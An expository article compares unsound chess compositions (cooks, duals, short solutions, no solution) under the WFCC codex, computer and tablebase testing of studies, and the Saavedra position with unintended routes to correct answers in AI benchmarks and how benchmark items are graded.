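# Cooks in chess problems and unintended routes to the answer in AI benchmarks

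## Chess problems and benchmark items: what each one asks and how it is marked

A chess problem is a position invented by a composer, with a task for the solver, such as "White mates in two". An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the responses, that researchers use to compare AI models. Both are open to a similar fault, in which the solver or model reaches the required result in a way the author never planned. Chess composers have dealt with this fault since the nineteenth century and have a written standard for it, while benchmark authors know about it but agree much less on what to do.

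### The composed chess problem

The standard is the World Federation for Chess Composition's *Codex of Chess Compositions* (2019). Under the codex, a composition usually consists of a position, a stipulation (the task, in words) and a solution (one or more sequences of moves that satisfy the stipulation). The composer's intended solution is called the author's solution, and under article 8 the problem may have no other. The codex expressly presents this part as a record of what composers already do, not as law.

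A composer invents the position in a chess problem rather than taking it from a game. Stephenson, in the *Introduction* on the British Chess Problem Society's website, explains that the position is built to show an idea, the theme, and that by convention some sequence of legal moves must be able to produce it, however unlikely those moves would be in play. The theme is the composer's reason for making the problem, though many players see only the puzzle. A solver who finds another way to mate may never see the theme.

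Thomas Taverner's prize-winning problem from the 1880s shows how much play the short stipulation "White mates in two" can involve. White's first move, the key, moves a rook to the corner square h1, where it threatens nothing. But Black has to move, and each of the nineteen legal replies weakens Black's own defence and lets White mate at once. If a black bishop moves to f7, it blocks a rook's guard of f5, and the white queen mates there. If a black rook moves to f7 instead, it blocks a bishop's guard of d5, and a white knight mates there. The theme is this interference between black rooks and bishops, which happens on four different squares.

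Taverner's problem is a direct mate, in which White moves first and must checkmate Black within a stated number of moves, whatever Black replies. Solvers call the shorter ones two-movers and three-movers. In a helpmate, Black moves first and both sides cooperate to checkmate Black in the stated number of moves. In a study, White must force a win or a draw, with no limit on the number of moves. In a shortest proof game, the solver gets a final position and a number of moves, and must reconstruct the game that led there from the ordinary starting position.

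In a proof game, the solver is given the final position and must find the moves that led to it, so the moves are the whole answer. One by Ernest Mortimer, in a version by Andrei Frolkin, shows the board after four moves by each side. White has lost a knight. Black has lost two centre pawns and, it seems, the knight that starts on g8. In the only game that works, White's knight captured the knight on b8, and the knight from g8 travelled to b8 and recaptured, although the natural guess is that White's knight made its capture on g8.

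### What a chess solver hands in

People also solve chess problems in competitions. Under the WFCC's *Rules for the WCSC and ECSC* (the world and European solving championships), solvers have six rounds over two days, with three problems per round and five points per problem. How much they have to write depends on the type of problem.

| Type | What the solver writes | How the five points fall |
|---|---|---|
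| Two-mover | The key alone | All five for the key |
| Three-mover | The key, any threat, and each full-length defence with White's second move | Split between the threat and the variations; the key alone normally earns nothing |
| Helpmate | Every move by both sides | The director fixes the split beforehand |
| Study | All moves up to an obvious win or draw | Split between White's moves |

The championship rules exclude problems about a position's past, so shortest proof games do not appear. FIDE, the international chess federation, gives similar guidance in its *Instructions about writing solutions* (2025) and shows how points are divided in a set of model answers (FIDE, 2025). For example, a solver earns 1.25 points each for the threat and three variations of a three-mover, and one point for each of the five White moves in the main line of a study.

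The marking can be strict. In one of those model answers, the key is a knight move to c5 that either of two knights could make, and a solver who does not specify the knight scores nothing. The WFCC is more lenient here and recommends that the director use common sense in such cases. It is stricter about hedging, and gives zero to a solver who writes down more solutions than the problem calls for if any of them is wrong. A solver who finds a cook, which is an unintended solution with a different first move, may submit it for the full five points because the fault is the composer's.

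None of this marking depends on the solver's reasoning. Somebody who picks the rook move in Taverner's problem because it looked odd, without checking the nineteen replies, scores the same five points as somebody who checked them all. The solving sheet for a two-mover is much like a short-answer exam, with one recorded answer and no working. Solvers write down a route only in the longer types, and that route is a line of moves on the board, not a record of their thinking.

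### The benchmark item

A benchmark item consists of a prompt for the model and a rule for marking its response. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reprints a simple example from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the model has to pick his likely destination from a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The reference answer, which the item's author recorded as correct, is "populated areas". The grader, which here need only be a few lines of code, compares the model's choice with this answer and returns a pass or a fail.

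*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to answer grade-school mathematics word problems, the metric is an exact match with the recorded answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. Another language model did at least some of the judging in 17.1%, and people rated responses in 13.0%.

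Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 questions from subject experts for *Humanity's Last Exam*, each with a known solution that is unambiguous and easy to verify. They rejected any question that the leading models of the time could already answer, and sent the rest through two stages of human review. This filter also removes questions those models could answer by a shortcut, but not questions with a shortcut that only a stronger model would find. Requiring an unambiguous answer is also less strict than article 8 of the chess codex, because a question with exactly one right answer can still have any number of routes to it.

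When the task is to do something, there may be no single reference answer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose items are reported faults in real software. The grader runs the project's tests, and a repair passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. The guide also recommends writing a reference solution for any such task, meaning a known working output that passes every grader, to prove that the task is possible and that the graders work. This serves the same purpose as the author's solution to a chess problem, though it isn't expected to be the only solution.

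Graders have their own version of the unspecified knight. Anthropic reports one that expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 wrong.

The score is normally the share of items passed, so a model that passes 1,500 of 2,500 scores 60%. Since a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators sometimes give it several attempts at each item and report either the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) or the chance that all of them do (pass^k). For example, a model that succeeds on three attempts in four will succeed on all of three independent attempts about 42% of the time, and on at least one of them about 98% of the time. Neither number measures how the model passed.

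### From a score to a claim about a model

Phan and colleagues make a fairly modest claim for their benchmark, that a high score would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers mostly go further and report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves. He points out that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, much more than how it does on a particular set of problems. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, make the same distinction between "mathematical reasoning" and accuracy at answering maths problems.

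Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure, should connect the two. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that nobody can observe directly. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence for construct validity.

One way to check whether a benchmark tests what its label says is to compare it with other benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Among capability benchmarks this was often not the case, and rankings agreed about as well across labels as within them, perhaps because the abilities go together in current models. A stranger case was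 BBQ, a social bias benchmark, whose accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. This is good reason to doubt a label, but a correlation between rankings cannot show which item went wrong or how a model got past it, whereas chess problemists check soundness one problem at a time.

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several ways a model can reach a right answer by a bad route, including memorised answers, spurious correlations and chains of reasoning whose errors happen to cancel out. Measurements of how often this happens vary widely. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks a model's reasoning about a supplied text step by step, 49.5% of the reasoning traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. That figure includes traces in which the model noticed and corrected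 the error, which wouldn't normally count as shortcuts.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports contrary evidence. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare, according to the model that checked them. The paper's explanation is that mathematics has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom produces the right one. When models only had to choose the better of two responses, they frequently chose correctly but gave a flawed reason. On this evidence, flawed reasoning is much more likely to produce the right answer to the question about Sammy, which has five options, than to a problem with a numerical answer. However, a large number of possible answers protects only against luck. A model that met the problem in training may reproduce a valid solution along with the number.

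An obvious remedy is to mark the route as well as the answer. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to judge whether the intermediate steps are valid and whether they faithfully reflect how the model got its answer. Anthropic gives nearly the opposite advice for agents, "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. In the same guide, Anthropic also recommends graders that a model cannot pass by exploiting a loophole, and it is not easy to follow both pieces of advice. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* cautions that a model's written reasoning may not be the computation that produced its answer. Chess problems do not have this difficulty, because the solution consists of the moves themselves, which anyone with a board can check.

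AI benchmarking has no settled code to appeal to yet. In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmarking for comment, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices in the area as "only beginning to emerge".

Chess composers avoid the choice between marking the answer and marking the route by trying to build each problem so that only one route exists. If a second route turns up, they treat the problem as defective. It is unclear how much of this practice benchmark authors can use, because their graders often receive only the final result, and some of the routes they did not plan for may be perfectly good.

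## Cook, dual, short solution and no solution

Articles 8 to 13 of the WFCC's codex cover soundness. Article 8 requires the author's solution to be the only one, articles 9 to 12 define four faults (cook, dual, short solution and no solution), and article 13 specifies which of them make a problem unsound. These rules come from the 2019 version, named after the congress in Vilnius, and the 2024 and 2025 congresses did not change them. According to the WFCC's *66th Ordinary Meeting (World Congress) Minutes* (2024), the codex committee had nothing to report. The only codex item in the next year's summary, the WFCC's *67th WCCC* (2025), is a proposal about deadlines for tourney awards.

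Three pieces are enough to show all four faults. White has a king on g6 and a pawn on a6, Black has only a king on h8, and the stipulation is "White mates in two".

The key is 1.a7, meaning that White's first move is to move a pawn to a7. White's king guards g7 and h7, so Black's only legal reply is 1...Kg8 (king to g8). White then mates with 2.a8=Q, promoting the pawn to a queen. The queen attacks the whole back rank, and White's king guards the three squares in front of Black's king. No other first move works, because promoting the pawn takes both of White's moves.

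### The four faults

A cook is a solution whose first move differs from that of the author's solution. If a second white pawn is added on b6, the problem has a cook, since 1.b7 Kg8 2.b8=Q is mate for the same reason as before. This line fully meets the stipulation, and if the composer had written down 1.b7 as the solution, 1.a7 would be the cook. The definition therefore depends partly on what the composer intended, so a solver given only the diagram could show that there were two solutions but not which was the cook.

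In a dual, the first move is the one the author intended, but after it there is more than one way to fulfil the stipulation. The original position, without any extra pawn, has a dual because White can also mate on the second move by promoting to a rook instead of a queen. A bishop or knight on a8 would not give check. In problems where the sides oppose each other, normally only White's alternatives count as duals, though Black's may be artistic defects, according to a footnote to the codex.

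The same position would have a short solution if the stipulation were "White mates in three", because White can still mate in two. In a direct mate the stated number is a maximum, so the solver has met the stipulation as worded, but the composer was wrong to suggest that White needs three moves.

However, a direct mate has no short solution in the codex's sense if at least one line of play needs the full number of moves. In most three-movers, some weak defence lets White mate on the second move, which is acceptable if another defence delays mate until the third. The a6-pawn position fails this test because Black has only one reply to 1.a7, and it loses in two.

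The last fault occurs when the task is again mate in two and a black pawn is added on a7. White's pawn cannot move and a king cannot give mate by itself, so there is no solution.

These categories can overlap. The 1999 codex of the PCCC, the FIDE commission that preceded the WFCC, added that a short solution could arise "by means of a cook or a dual". The 2019 version omits this, but it is still true. If the composer of the mate in three had intended a different first move, 1.a7 would be both a cook and a short solution.

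### The verdict depends on the type of problem

| Fault | Direct mate | Helpmate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Unsound | Unsound | Unsound |
| Dual | A defect for the judge to weigh | Unsound, apart from some promotions on the last move | Unsound only if serious and in the main line |
| Short solution | Unsound, unless some line needs the full length | Unsound | Cannot occur, as there is no move limit |
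| No solution | Unsound | Unsound | Unsound |

The a6-pawn position also works as a helpmate in two. Helpmate notation gives Black's move first, so the solution is 1.Kg8 a7 2.Kh8 a8=Q mate. Every move before the promotion is forced. If Black plays 2.Kf8 instead, the king can escape the queen's check via e7.

With the white pawn back on b6, White can play either a7 or b7 after 1.Kg8, and both lead to mate. This pawn produced a cook in the direct mate, but it produces a dual in the helpmate, because Black makes the first move of the solution and that move is the same in both lines. The pawn still spoils the problem, but only because a dual makes a helpmate unsound.

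The codex gives no reason why duals are fatal in a helpmate but not in a direct mate, though the different shapes of the solutions suggest one. In a direct mate Black has several defences, and the solution branches to answer each one. Taverner's two-mover has nineteen replies to the key, and a second mate after one of the less interesting replies would leave the interference between rooks and bishops intact. A helpmate has no defences and its solution is a single line of moves, so if one move can be replaced, there is no other branch to show the idea.

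The codex makes an exception for promotions. In help-play (problems in which the two sides cooperate), it allows a choice on the final move between promoted pieces with partly the same power, such as queen and rook or queen and bishop. According to a footnote, composers normally tolerate such duals in other types of problem too. This covers both forms of the a6-pawn position. A queen can move however a rook can, so whenever a promoted rook would mate along a rank, a queen on the same square would too, and the composer can seldom prevent it.

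The judge of the tourney decides how much other duals in a direct mate matter. The judge also decides this for unintended multiple refutations of a try, which is a first move that nearly works. Composers usually want exactly one reply to refute a try, and a second refutation means the try was further from working. A problem can have several of these blemishes and still be sound, although it may not win a prize.

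The a6-pawn position would be unsound as a study with the stipulation "White wins". White has seven legal first moves and all seven win, because Black's king is too far away to catch the pawn even if White's king first wastes a move. Six of the seven are therefore cooks. The position had a unique key as a mate in two only because White had to mate within two moves, and a study has no such limit.

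### What counts as a second solution in a study

The codex's rule for studies is less clear than its other rules. A study is unsound if the stipulation can be fulfilled by any method that differs from the author's solution. But according to the same paragraph, only serious duals in the main line may make a study unsound, and composers normally tolerate many kinds of dual even there. Taken literally, the first statement contradicts the second. In practice, somebody has to decide whether a deviation is a different method or the same method with a detour, and under the codex the judge decides how serious a dual is.

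The 1999 version was more helpful on this point. In a study, it counted any method that differed from the author's intention as a cook, whether or not it began on the first move. A dual was an equally effective deviation, and the text listed three kinds: the same moves in another order, a long manoeuvre in which a piece reaches its goal through a different square, and a delay that only prolongs the solution. The 2019 version defines both words the same way for every type and treats studies differently in the verdict instead. A quite different win that starts on move four is no longer a cook under article 9, but it still invalidates the study.

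Most people who compose studies use these terms more loosely. Hornecker (2021), in *Many cooks spoil the study*, calls any incorrectness in a study a cook, including a refutation, which is a defence that stops White from winning. In an email that Hornecker prints, the Dutch composer Harold van der Heijden also calls refutations cooks, and adds that "dual" is unclear because some people use it only for minor cases.

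The studies in Hornecker's article are easy to classify under the stricter terms. In one by Josef Hasek from 1940, White was supposed to win by 1.h7+ Kh8 2.Qa1. But Black can reply with a pawn move to d4 and then offer the queen. When White takes it, Black has no legal move and the game is drawn by stalemate, so the study has no solution. Hornecker's own study with Martin Minski and Iuri Akobia, which won fourth prize in a 2006 tourney, has a true cook. The solution was meant to start with a pawn capture on e7. The three composers had considered a rook move to c8 and thought Black could draw against it, but in 2017 van der Heijden found the win.

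The corrected version of a prize-winning study by Bondarenko and Kuznetsov contains a milder case. Late in the solution, White's king can waste a move by going to d2 without spoiling the win. Hornecker saw no way to prevent this and let it stand as a "loss-of-time dual". This dual belongs with the delays on the 1999 list.

Hornecker also considers a study in which White has a second way to win and the author's way turns out to fail. The study then has exactly one solution, but it is usually still incorrect because the author's intention is lost. It also fails Article 8, which requires that the author's solution be the only one that solves the position.

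Faulty studies are common. In a proposal printed in the WFCC's *WCCC 2025 Agenda* (2025), the Finnish Chess Problem Society wrote that a third of the studies in the leading database are said to be, or to have been, incorrect. The same agenda puts van der Heijden's database at 93,839 studies, so if that is the one the society meant, about 31,000 studies are affected. The society didn't break the figure down by type of fault. It was also arguing that computer checking has made soundness easier to achieve and that studies should no longer earn extra points towards composers' titles. But it offered the figure as a description of the past, and Hornecker's examples give no reason to think it far-fetched.

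Some websites trace the word "cook" to Eugene B. Cook, a nineteenth-century American problemist. Van der Heijden thinks there is no proof of this, and Hornecker agrees that there is probably no connection. Van der Heijden takes "I cooked a study" to mean something like "I wasted a study", which would fit the ordinary verb about as well as the surname.

### Several intended solutions

Many helpmates have two or more intended solutions, often chosen to match or contrast with each other, and the solver is expected to find them all. The codex permits this if the composer expressly states it (article 8), and the number of solutions should appear with the diagram (article 21). If the caption is "2 solutions", a third solution is a cook or a dual, depending on where it branches off.

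The same condition applies to set play, which in a helpmate is a line that works if White moves first instead of Black. The a6-pawn helpmate has set play in which White plays a7, Black's king goes to g8, and White promotes with mate. Under the codex, set play in a helpmate is part of the author's solution, so a composer publishing this position would need to mention this line.

A chess diagram does not show whether a king or rook has already moved, and castling is legal only if neither has. By convention, solvers may assume that castling is available unless they can prove otherwise. Occasionally they can prove that either of two castling rights may exist, but not both. The solution then has mutually exclusive parts, one for each possible history, and the solver gives them all. Each history has only one solution, although the problem can appear to have two.

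Shortest proof games are the strictest case. The codex has no separate soundness article for them, but because both sides cooperate to reach the final position, composers treat them like other help-play and require even the order of the moves to be unique. The position after 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, for example, would not work as a proof game, since 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 also reaches it.

Mortimer's four-move game, in Frolkin's version, is sound because each move depends on an earlier one. It runs 1.Nf3 e5 2.Nxe5 Ne7 3.Nxd7 Nec6 4.Nxb8 Nxb8, where "x" marks a capture. For example, Black's pawn must move from e7 to e5 before Black's knight can move to e7 or White's knight can capture on e5.

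A proof game also fails if a shorter game reaches the same position, because the number of moves in the caption is meant to be the minimum. A short solution to a direct mate embarrasses the composer but is technically a success for the solver, whereas a shorter proof game contradicts the stipulation.

A proof game printed in *Probleemblad*, a Dutch problem magazine, in 1999 has two intended solutions, and it is a good test of the definitions. The solver sees the position after White's seventh move. In both solutions a white pawn advances from b2 to b8 and promotes. In one it becomes a queen and goes to d1 to replace the original queen, which Black has captured there. In the other it becomes a bishop and replaces the original bishop on c1. Both solutions end in the same position, where the promoted piece looks like an original piece that never moved.

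The two games share their first five single moves and diverge at Black's third move. The caption gives the problem two solutions, and both are sound. If the composer had intended only one, the other would be a dual under article 10 and would ruin the problem. The same moves can therefore be a defect or the whole point of the problem, depending on what the composer knew and declared.

### The Saavedra position

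The most famous failed stipulation in chess appeared in May 1895 in Georges Barbier's column in the *Glasgow Weekly Citizen*. The position had a white king on b6 and pawn on c7 against a black king on a1 and rook on d5. Black was to move and draw.

White is about to promote, so Black has to keep giving check. The rook checks down the d-file while the white king walks down the b-file (1...Rd6+ 2.Kb5 Rd5+ 3.Kb4 Rd4+ 4.Kb3 Rd3+). The king must not step onto the c-file too early. After 2.Kc5, for example, Black plays 2...Rd1, and if White promotes to a queen, 3...Rc1+ wins the queen.

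White's king reaches c2, where it attacks the rook and covers c1. Barbier's idea was 5...Rd4. If White now makes a queen, Black checks on c4 and the queen has to capture the rook, which leaves Black with no legal move, so the game is drawn by stalemate.

Fernando Saavedra, a Spanish priest living in Glasgow, found that White could promote to a rook instead. The trick on c4 then fails because a rook capturing there does not guard a2, so Black's king can move. White also threatens mate on a8. Black's only defence is to move the rook to a4. White's king then steps to b3, attacking the rook and threatening mate on c1, and Black cannot meet both threats.

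In the codex's terms, Barbier's problem had no solution, because Black could not draw. A new stipulation turned the position into a study in which White wins, and Saavedra's refutation became the solution. The pawn now usually starts one square back, on c6, so that White moves first. The study has carried Saavedra's name ever since, and Barbier's original problem is remembered mainly as the mistake that led to it.

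In the a6-pawn position, promoting to a queen or a rook on a8 works equally well, and composers ignore the difference. People still print this study because the choice on c8 is forced, since a rook wins and a queen only draws.

However, this study, perhaps the best known ever composed, has a dual in its main line. When the rook checks on d4, White's king can go to c3 instead of b3. Black's best reply is to move the rook back to d1. The king then goes to c2 and the rook returns to d4, which gives the same position on the same move as if the king had gone to b3. The dual doesn't bother anyone much, because White still has to find the rook promotion.

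### Why composers want a single solution

A player who has two ways to give mate in a game can be happy with either. A problem is expected to have exactly one because its composer is trying to create what the first article of the codex calls "artistic effects or constructional feats", and neither is worth much if the solver can bypass it.

Problemists also admire economical positions, in which every piece has a purpose. With white pawns on both a6 and b6, White would still mate in two if either pawn were removed, so one of them is unnecessary. But economy can conflict with avoiding cooks, because the usual way to stop a cook is to add a piece, and a piece that only stops a cook is not very economical. The added piece may also allow another cook. A black pawn on b7 would block 1.b7 in the a6-pawn position, but White could then capture it with 1.axb7 and promote on b8.

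Uniqueness also shows that the composer intended the solution. Anybody can set up a position in which White has some way to win. If there is only one winning line and it is surprising, it is very unlikely to be there by accident. This may be why composers care so little about the choice between a queen and a rook on a8. A queen can do everything a rook can, so the choice doesn't show whether the composer had an idea. It may also be why they forgive a wasted king move in a study but not a second way to win.

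In the specimen championship rules that the WFCC prints with the codex, solvers have twenty minutes for a round of two-movers. A solver who finds a cook loses no points, but has to trust their own analysis over the assumption that the problem is sound. A problem with no solution is worse for solvers. They may spend most of the round looking for a key that does not exist, and under those rules everyone scores zero for the problem, including a solver who has worked out that no solution exists.

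## How a second chess solution is ruled out

A composer can prove that a mate in two has no cook. The rules determine every legal move and the stipulation limits the number of moves, so a program can play through every line and list the first moves that work. A question in ordinary language can't be checked this way, because no rules define the permitted steps to an answer.

### Trying every line

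The a6-pawn position (White's king on g6 and pawn on a6 against Black's king on h8, with mate in two) is small enough to search by hand. White has seven legal first moves, one with the pawn and six with the king. A program can start with any of them, say 1.a7, and list Black's legal replies, in this case only 1...Kg8. It then lists White's nine legal second moves and checks each for mate. Promoting to a queen or a rook gives mate, so 1.a7 solves the problem.

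A first move has to lead to mate against every reply, so one good defence is enough to rule it out. After 1.Kf5 Kg8, White again has nine second moves, and none of them is mate, so the program can discard 1.Kf5 without checking Black's other two replies. Discarding the other five king moves in the same way proves that 1.a7 is the only key. Even without this shortcut, the search covers only 93 lines, each with a white move, a black move and another white move.

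For a mate in three, the program plays each first move and each reply, then searches each resulting position as a mate in two. Each extra move adds another such layer. A mate in *n* takes 2*n* − 1 single moves, because White makes *n* and Black makes one fewer. If both sides always had, say, 30 legal moves, there would be 30 to the power 2*n* − 1 lines.

| Stipulation | Single moves per line | All lines | Fewest lines needed to rule out 29 wrong first moves |
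|---|---|---|---|
| Mate in two | 3 | 27,000 | 870 |
| Mate in three | 5 | 24.3 million | 26,100 |
| Mate in four | 7 | About 21.9 billion | 783,000 |

The last column assumes that the program always tries Black's best defence first. It then needs only one reply to each white move, but still has to try all 30 of White's continuations. No program guesses that well every time, but good guesses save a great deal of work. They don't make the result any less certain, because a defence that works refutes White's move completely, whatever led the program to try it first.

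Finding duals takes more work than finding cooks. A program that only checks whether 1.a7 works can stop as soon as it finds the queen promotion, but then it won't report the rook promotion. To list the duals, it has to keep searching after it finds a mate.

The shortcut doesn't work for helpmates, because Black cooperates with White and so no black move counts as a refutation. Any black move might belong to a second solution, and the program can skip a line only if it can show that mate is no longer possible in the remaining moves. With 30 possible moves per turn, a helpmate in two has 810,000 lines and a helpmate in three has 729 million.

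### Testing programs

This growth was a practical problem for the first people who tested compositions by computer. One of them, who checked new problems for the German magazine *Die Schwalbe*, recalls on the website Julia's Fairies that a program called Ollie needed up to an hour for a complex helpmate in two, and that helpmates in three were "virtually impossible". With 900 times as many lines to search, an hour would become more than five weeks. Ollie also ran on somebody else's computer, so the tester first looked for cooks by hand and sent on only the best of the problems that passed.

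Popeye is probably the best known of the programs that followed. Philippe Schnoebelen wrote it in 1983, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Popeye*, and later released the code as free software. A group of volunteers rewrote it and now maintains it. The user enters a position and a stipulation, and Popeye looks for all the solutions. It also handles fairy chess problems, which have altered rules or invented pieces. Other programs include Alybadix, which dates from the same period as Ollie, and Jacobi, which can search for the moves that lead from one given position to another.

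Magazines and databases often print "C+", for "computer tested", beside a problem. It means that a program searched the position to the full length of the stipulation and found only the author's solution. For a mate in two, this amounts to a proof, provided that the program has no bugs and the user entered the problem correctly. Entering it correctly is harder than it sounds. According to Jacobi's manual, *Entering Problems*, Jacobi assumes that White moves first when it searches for a route between two positions, while Popeye assumes that Black does. A user who forgets this will test a different problem from the one intended.

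The mark doesn't show whether the problem is original or good. It also may not cover duals in a direct mate, if the tester searched only for keys.

It is hard to say how many older mate problems failed when computers first checked them, because good counts seem to exist only for studies. The counts for studies come from a different method, because a study, unlike a mate problem, cannot normally be searched to the end.

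### Studies and tablebases

A study has no move limit, so if a program searches 20 moves deep after an unintended first move and finds no win, a win may still begin to show on move 21. Whether the move wins has a definite answer in principle, because chess has a finite number of positions, but from an ordinary starting position there are far too many for a program to search them all.

When only a few pieces are on the board, a program can work backwards from checkmate instead. It first marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if the side to move can reach a lost position for the opponent, and as lost if every legal move gives the opponent a won position. It repeats this step until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures and promotions lead to endings with different pieces, which the program must have solved already. The result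 is an endgame tablebase, a table of results for every position with those pieces.

Tablebases remove the problem of the missing move limit because they contain a position's outcome however many moves it takes to reach. *Tablebase revelations*, a 2026 article on irlchess.com, links to a position where the win takes 584 moves. In an over-the-board game, the defender could stop such a win by claiming a draw, which the rules allow after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

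A program that builds a tablebase has to include promotions to every piece. *Op1*, an announcement from the free chess website Lichess, gives the example of rook and three pawns against rook and pawn. To get these positions right, a program first needs the results of 175 other eight-piece endings that promotions can lead to. If it considered only promotions to a queen, it would need eight, but some of its results would be wrong. For example, a table that ignored promotion to a rook would list the Saavedra position as a draw, as Barbier did.

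Complete tables now exist for positions with up to seven pieces, counting both kings. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free set in 2018, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. A set from 2012 took up around 140 terabytes, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, while one in de Man's format takes up a little over 18.

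Eight pieces are much harder, with about 38 quadrillion legal positions, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. In February 2026 Lichess, working with Marc Bourzutschky, who has worked on these tables for more than twenty years, put online the tables for positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote until a capture leaves seven pieces, and the tables for seven already exist, which saves most of the work. The new tables cover only 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

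Lichess says that full eight-piece tables "are not on the horizon". De Man has since written a program that could in principle generate them on ordinary hardware. In May 2026, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, he estimated that the complete set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). He doesn't expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030.

Testing a study with a tablebase means looking up every alternative to White's intended moves. If none of them wins, the solution is unique from that point on. If one also wins, as the king move to c3 does in the Saavedra position, a person still has to decide whether it is a second method or a longer route to the intended win.

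### How many old studies failed

Most studies start with more than seven pieces, so the tables usually apply only to the later part of the solution. In *Endgame table testing of studies*, van der Heijden, Bleicher and Haworth (2010) searched van der Heijden's database for studies in which White was supposed to draw but the main line reached a position with six or fewer pieces that was not a draw. They still found faults in some 1,500 studies, 700 of which had no previously reported fault. A companion article by van der Heijden and colleagues did the same for studies in which White was supposed to win.

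*Data-Mining Chess Databases* (Bleicher, Haworth and van der Heijden, 2010) describes a wider comparison, using a later edition of the database with 76,132 studies. Of these, 3,068 (about 4%) had at least one main-line position whose true result did not fit the stipulation. In some of these cases the fault was only a typing error in the database.

This is well below the one-third that the Finnish Chess Problem Society mentioned, but the two figures measure different things. The 4% includes only wrong results in positions with six or fewer pieces, so it is best read as a minimum. A study in which White can win in two quite different ways would not be counted, because its result is right throughout. A mistake on move two, with twelve pieces on the board, would also be missed if the rest of the line were correct.

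### Beyond the tables

With more pieces, composers rely on chess engines, which are programs that analyse games. An engine looks a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates who is better, so its result is often very good evidence but not proof. Emil Vlasák, a study composer consulted by Hornecker, says that a fast modern computer running the engine Stockfish solves the vast majority of studies in seconds or minutes. The exceptions are studies with a very unusual point, solutions tens of moves deep, and blocked positions and fortresses, in which the weaker side can't be forced out of a defensive set-up. For these, Vlasák recommends trying another engine and, above all, analysing along with it.

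Hornecker runs an engine and examines only the lines that look suspicious, for example because the engine gives one side an advantage of half a pawn or more where the composer expected a draw. He admits that this isn't completely accurate but thinks it's the best use of time. Composers publish about 1,000 new studies a year, according to ChessBase's *Harold van der Heijden*, so there is a lot to check.

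An engine can choose the winning move without evaluating the position as won. Albert Silver gives an example in ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* (2022). In a game from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship, Black could force mate in 370 moves, and only moving a rook to a2 kept the win. A strong engine with six-piece tablebases picked that move after a minute on a modern laptop, but rated Black as only slightly better. Someone using the engine to test the position as a "Black wins" study would probably have concluded that the study had no solution.

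Silver also describes a study whose cook was wrong. White was supposed to draw by giving check with the rook on move three, and a cook hunter had claimed that a king move to h5 drew as well. Bourzutschky found a reply that seems to win for Black. Part of his reasoning was that the position would be lost for White without the pawns, and that the pawns appeared to help Black if anything. But the intended solution also fails. It was meant to end with Black capturing a queen and giving stalemate, but the eight-piece tables show that Black can decline the queen and win in two ways, an option that apparently nobody had seriously considered.

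Honest testing could still miss a cook, as it did in Hornecker's 2006 prize-winner with Minski and Akobia. The three composers had three computers to help them, and they analysed the rook move to c8 that later turned out to be the cook. But they followed it with a rook move to d2 on White's third turn, which only draws.

Nearly eleven years after publication, Van der Heijden discovered that the same rook wins if it goes to f2 instead. This counts as a cook only if White can beat every defence, and some are hard to beat. In one that Hornecker analyses, Black's knight goes to d6 on move five and White's win is not clear until move 13. Hornecker writes that this line "was beyond human and engine power in 2006". The composers could reasonably have believed then that the study was sound, but no test available to them could have proved it.

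### Uniqueness as a threshold

Programs now also invent puzzles, and their developers need an automatic test for uniqueness. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained models at Google DeepMind on puzzles that Lichess had extracted from real games. They then rewarded one of the models for producing positions with a single solution that was hard to find.

These puzzles usually ask for the best move rather than mate in a fixed number of moves. Whether a line mates in two has a definite answer, but a puzzle that asks for the best move needs a threshold for how much better that move must be. Feng and colleagues use an engine to estimate the winning chances after each move. They count a move as unique if its winning chances exceed those of the second-best move by at least 0.5, and they repeat this comparison along the engine's main line.

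Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, use the same margin and print the formula for winning chances:

*w* = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208*c*)) − 1

Here *c* is the engine's evaluation in hundredths of a pawn, and *w* runs from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A move that leads to a three-pawn advantage has a *w* of about 0.50, so it barely counts as unique if the second-best move leads to an equal position.

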